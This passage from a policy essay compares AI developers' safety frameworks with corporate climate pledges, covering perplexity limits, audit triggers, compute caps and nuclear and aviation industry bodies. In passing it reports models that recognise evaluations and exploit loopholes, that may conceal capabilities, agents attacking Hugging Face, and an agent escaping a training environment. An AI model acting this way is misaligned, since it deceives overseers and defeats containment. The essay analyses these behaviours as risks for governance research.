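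Legislators can reduce the problem by deciding more of the frameworks' content themselves. If a law required every developer to test at least every three months, a company would gain nothing by leaving the interval out of its framework. The EU Code's detailed measures go some way towards this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice.

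Audits alone will not solve the problem of vague frameworks, because these are the easiest to comply with. If a company promises to "consider" pausing, an auditor in Illinois will nearly always find that it kept its promise. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the legal test is whether the developer has complied. A regulator with the power to reject a framework as too vague could prevent this problem, as could a minimum standard written by someone other than the developer.

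## Where does the comparison with climate fail?

Climate pledges can be a useful precedent for AI even where the comparison fails. Hatz (2025) makes a similar point about nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Hatz argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, in reply to critics who often object that the two fields are too different. Some of the differences between climate and AI weaken the lessons AI policy can take from climate pledges, while others make those lessons more urgent.

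### AI risk has no tonne

Companies disagree about how to count their emissions, for example over renewable energy certificates, but they all count in tonnes. AI developers have no common unit for risk. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve safety frameworks scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

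In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a partial remedy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

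If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model gives the correct word a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

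Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of what recent models can do. Figures for four OpenAI models, from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, show how much a limit could miss:

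| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, which is better | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, also had similar scores.

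Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could do something similar less obviously. Suppose it trains a model with a perplexity of 4 to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a billion, and to predict the other 99 as before. The model's perplexity rises to about 4.9, so it appears much weaker while keeping nearly all its ability.

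The third drawback is that developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

If Halden Appliances had a climate target for scopes 1 and 2 only, it could close a factory, buy the same parts from a supplier and report a cut in emissions. A perplexity limit would leave a similar gap, because it covers pretraining but not other sources of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much progress would escape such a limit. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it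 did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. On that estimate, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading closed models.

Pachocki had already listed the neglect of later training among the problems with his proposal, so these objections can't be dismissed as rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Kaplan wants developers to also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges it, because a number is harder to fudge than a written argument that a model is safe.

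Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not measure its risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but a model that anyone can download can be far more dangerous than an equally capable one behind strong safeguards. This difference weakens the climate precedent most where researchers compared a target with a scientific pathway or calculated the outcome of an abandoned target. It strengthens the lesson about partial coverage, because a developer can shift its work to whatever the measure leaves out.

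### Dates and triggers

A capability threshold depends on tests instead of a date, so a developer can postpone its own deadline in a way that Halden can't. But a threshold also has a large advantage, because nobody can predict capabilities well enough to rely on a date alone. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to have safeguards against highly dangerous cyber abilities in place by 2030, the promise would have come due more than three years after its Astra model reached the "Critical" threshold in September 2026.

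A trigger works only if the developer tests often enough and leaves a margin for progress between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some test, and each month of development adds 4 points. If the developer tests every three months, a model could gain 12 points before anyone notices, so safeguards have to be ready at a threshold of 88 points. With tests every six months, the threshold has to drop to 76. If progress then doubles to 8 points a month, it has to drop to 52. A fixed threshold therefore gives less protection as development speeds up.

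This arithmetic also assumes that the test measures the model's real ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Climate policy had a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers created that difference on purpose, whereas a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A developer could then report in good faith that its model was below the threshold when it was not.

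Shared dates also help outsiders check results. More than a thousand companies had targets for 2020, so Jiang and colleagues knew when to look for the results and could count the targets that had disappeared. AI thresholds have no common year, so when a developer reports nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found its model well below the threshold or didn't run the test. Regular reports therefore matter more in AI than in climate policy, and they need to include the tests in which a model did not reach a threshold.

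### When a company can't catch up later

A company that misses a climate target can limit the damage by cutting faster afterwards, as SBTi's rule on steeper cuts requires. The extra emissions in the meantime still do harm, but they are a small and measurable addition to a problem that builds up over decades.

The rule would make little sense for some AI failures. If thieves copy a model's weights, better security the following year won't undo the theft. If someone uses a poorly protected model to make a biological weapon, the developer cannot compensate by protecting its next model twice as well. Stelling and colleagues argue that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that AI developers may not be able to if an early accident is global or irreversible. They add that capabilities may improve before safeguards exist, and that a model might conceal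 what it can do.

Net-zero research has also relied on hindsight. The first large count of missed 2020 targets took five years to appear, and AI safety frameworks have not existed for that long.

The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that AI safety frameworks work, because catastrophes should be extremely rare. The twelve companies that had published a framework by the end of 2025 have operated under them for a combined total of roughly 25 years. If each company had a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, which would be alarming, there would still be a 47 per cent chance (0.97²⁵) that none had happened yet. By contrast, researchers had hundreds of results to count for companies' 2020 climate targets, so they could establish with reasonable confidence that most companies met them.

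People can learn from smaller AI failures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Both incidents revealed weaknesses in how the company contained its models. But some dangers may come without such warning, and outsiders benefit from a near miss only if the developer tells them about it.

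Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Climate regulators faced this dilemma too, but they could spend years trying out reporting rules without one company's mistake causing a disaster.

### A few developers instead of thousands

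SBTi deals with thousands of companies, so inspecting each one in detail would be very expensive. There are only about nine leading AI developers, and a modest team of inspectors could spend months at each.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that such inspectors could check how each developer divides its computing power between uses such as serving customers, safeguards and research to make models more capable. Developers would regularly disclose these figures, and an independent auditor would verify them. In their example, a developer uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable and 4 per cent for other research, which includes safety. Developers could then agree to cap the first figure. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress by a year.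 An auditor can count computing power, which makes it more comparable to tonnes of emissions than a risk score is. But developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing power, so a cap would restrict them less over time.

Having so few companies also makes each broken promise more serious. Suppose every company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its pledge. Among 1,000 manufacturers with pledges of equal size, about 900 will keep theirs, delivering about 90 per cent of the promised cuts. Among nine AI developers deciding independently, the chance that all nine keep their promises is only 39 per cent (0.9⁹). The average is a sensible measure of progress on emissions because they add up, but when one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the least reliable of the nine matters most.

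AI developers influence one another's decisions, so one defection can lead to others, especially where their frameworks let them relax a safeguard because a rival has. Halden's departure from a climate alliance might embarrass the remaining members, but its 2 million tonnes of emissions are about 0.004 per cent of the world's annual total.

### Would a developer that pauses be overtaken?

When Halden cuts its emissions, the climate benefits even if no other manufacturer does the same, but if a developer declines to build a dangerous model, a competitor may build it instead. OpenAI uses this argument to support shared limits, which it says would keep cautious developers from being left behind.

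Climate and AI differ only in degree in how much rivals can offset one company's restraint. If BP had cut its oil production as promised, other producers could have sold more and cancelled part of the benefit. A pause in AI can also do some good whatever rivals do, because a model that doesn't exist can't escape control or be stolen.

Developers have also shown that they can withstand short pauses. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it resumed work and remained one of the leaders. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model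 to improve later ones. Anthropic made these decisions without waiting for its competitors to agree. These examples are evidence that a developer can stop for weeks, but not that it could stop for a year.

Researchers can keep working during a pause. Larsen and colleagues warn that a developer under a perplexity limit could keep discovering better training methods, then catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or the limit was relaxed. They rightly treat this as a weakness of limits, since it makes breaking one more tempting. But it also means that a developer that pauses alone may fall less far behind than the length of the pause suggests.

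*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) takes the objection further with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Accidents do delay development. OpenAI, for example, interrupted training after the Hugging Face incident. Careful developers may avoid some such interruptions, but nobody has shown that this saves as much time as the extra care takes.

How much a company loses by coming second also matters. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an "arms race", because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a specific weapon. A developer that falls a few months behind may lose customers without losing everything. But Hatz also describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, investment in safety can even increase overall risk,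 because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

The fear of being overtaken is therefore a good reason to doubt a company's promise to stop for a year while close rivals continue, but not to refuse a six-week delay for better security. Climate research is little help in judging where a promise stops being believable between these two cases, because few net-zero pledges require a company to give up its main product.

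### What aviation and nuclear power had

Aviation and nuclear power have more experience with failures that can kill many people at once. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from each industry and describe industry bodies as key to improving safety in both. They think bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could play a similar role.

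American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. The operators' chief executives learn the grades, but the public generally does not. A federal law gives the operators a financial reason to care about one another's grades. Each must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them must contribute.

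In aviation, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings American airlines, manufacturers and the government together to study safety data and deal with hazards before they cause a crash. Gizmodo puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at less than 1 in 98 million. European law requires people in the industry to report safety incidents, and organisations and authorities then share the information (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026).

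The voluntary bodies in both industries had support that AI developers mostly lack:

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong. Another meltdown could have threatened every plant | Partial. A crash can put people off flying, but also off one airline in particular | Partial. An incident brings calls to regulate everyone, but customers can switch to a rival |
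| Insurance | Compulsory, with shared payments after a major accident | Compulsory cover for liability | No shared payments |
| A regulator behind the industry body | It can shut down a plant | It can ground an airline or a type of aircraft | The EU can impose fines, but no American regulator has to license a model |
| Agreed safety tests | Largely | Largely | Disputed |
| Competition between members | Weak at first, because most American utilities had local monopolies | Strong | Strong |

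The last row shows why nuclear power is a less promising model than it first appears. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by letting an engineer from Georgia inspect its reactor. Airlines are a better comparison, because they compete fiercely on fares and routes but still share safety data. But a rival airline can learn little about winning passengers from a near-miss report, while details of an AI incident may reveal how a developer trains its models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

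Hatz describes research by Ding that found the same obstacle between countries, in American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. More complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining them could expose sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum considers AI to be at an early stage in developing ways to share safety information, and looks to aviation and nuclear energy for lessons.

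Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which voluntary bodies succeeded, so their cases can show how such bodies work but not how often they fail. They also address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they don't expect the industry to manage alone. RAND, a research organisation, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power and chemicals. It likewise thinks competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation, but it warns that very strict government rules could hold back innovation and exclude small firms.

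The nuclear operators also founded their institute only after a serious accident. AI developers would need to act before an accident, without the shock that persuaded utilities to open their plants to each other. A law making developers share the cost of damage could create part of the same motive. If one of nine developers caused 10 billion dollars of damage beyond its insurance and all nine had to split that cost equally, each would owe about 1.1 billion. Every developer would have a reason to ask how well the other eight had tested their models.
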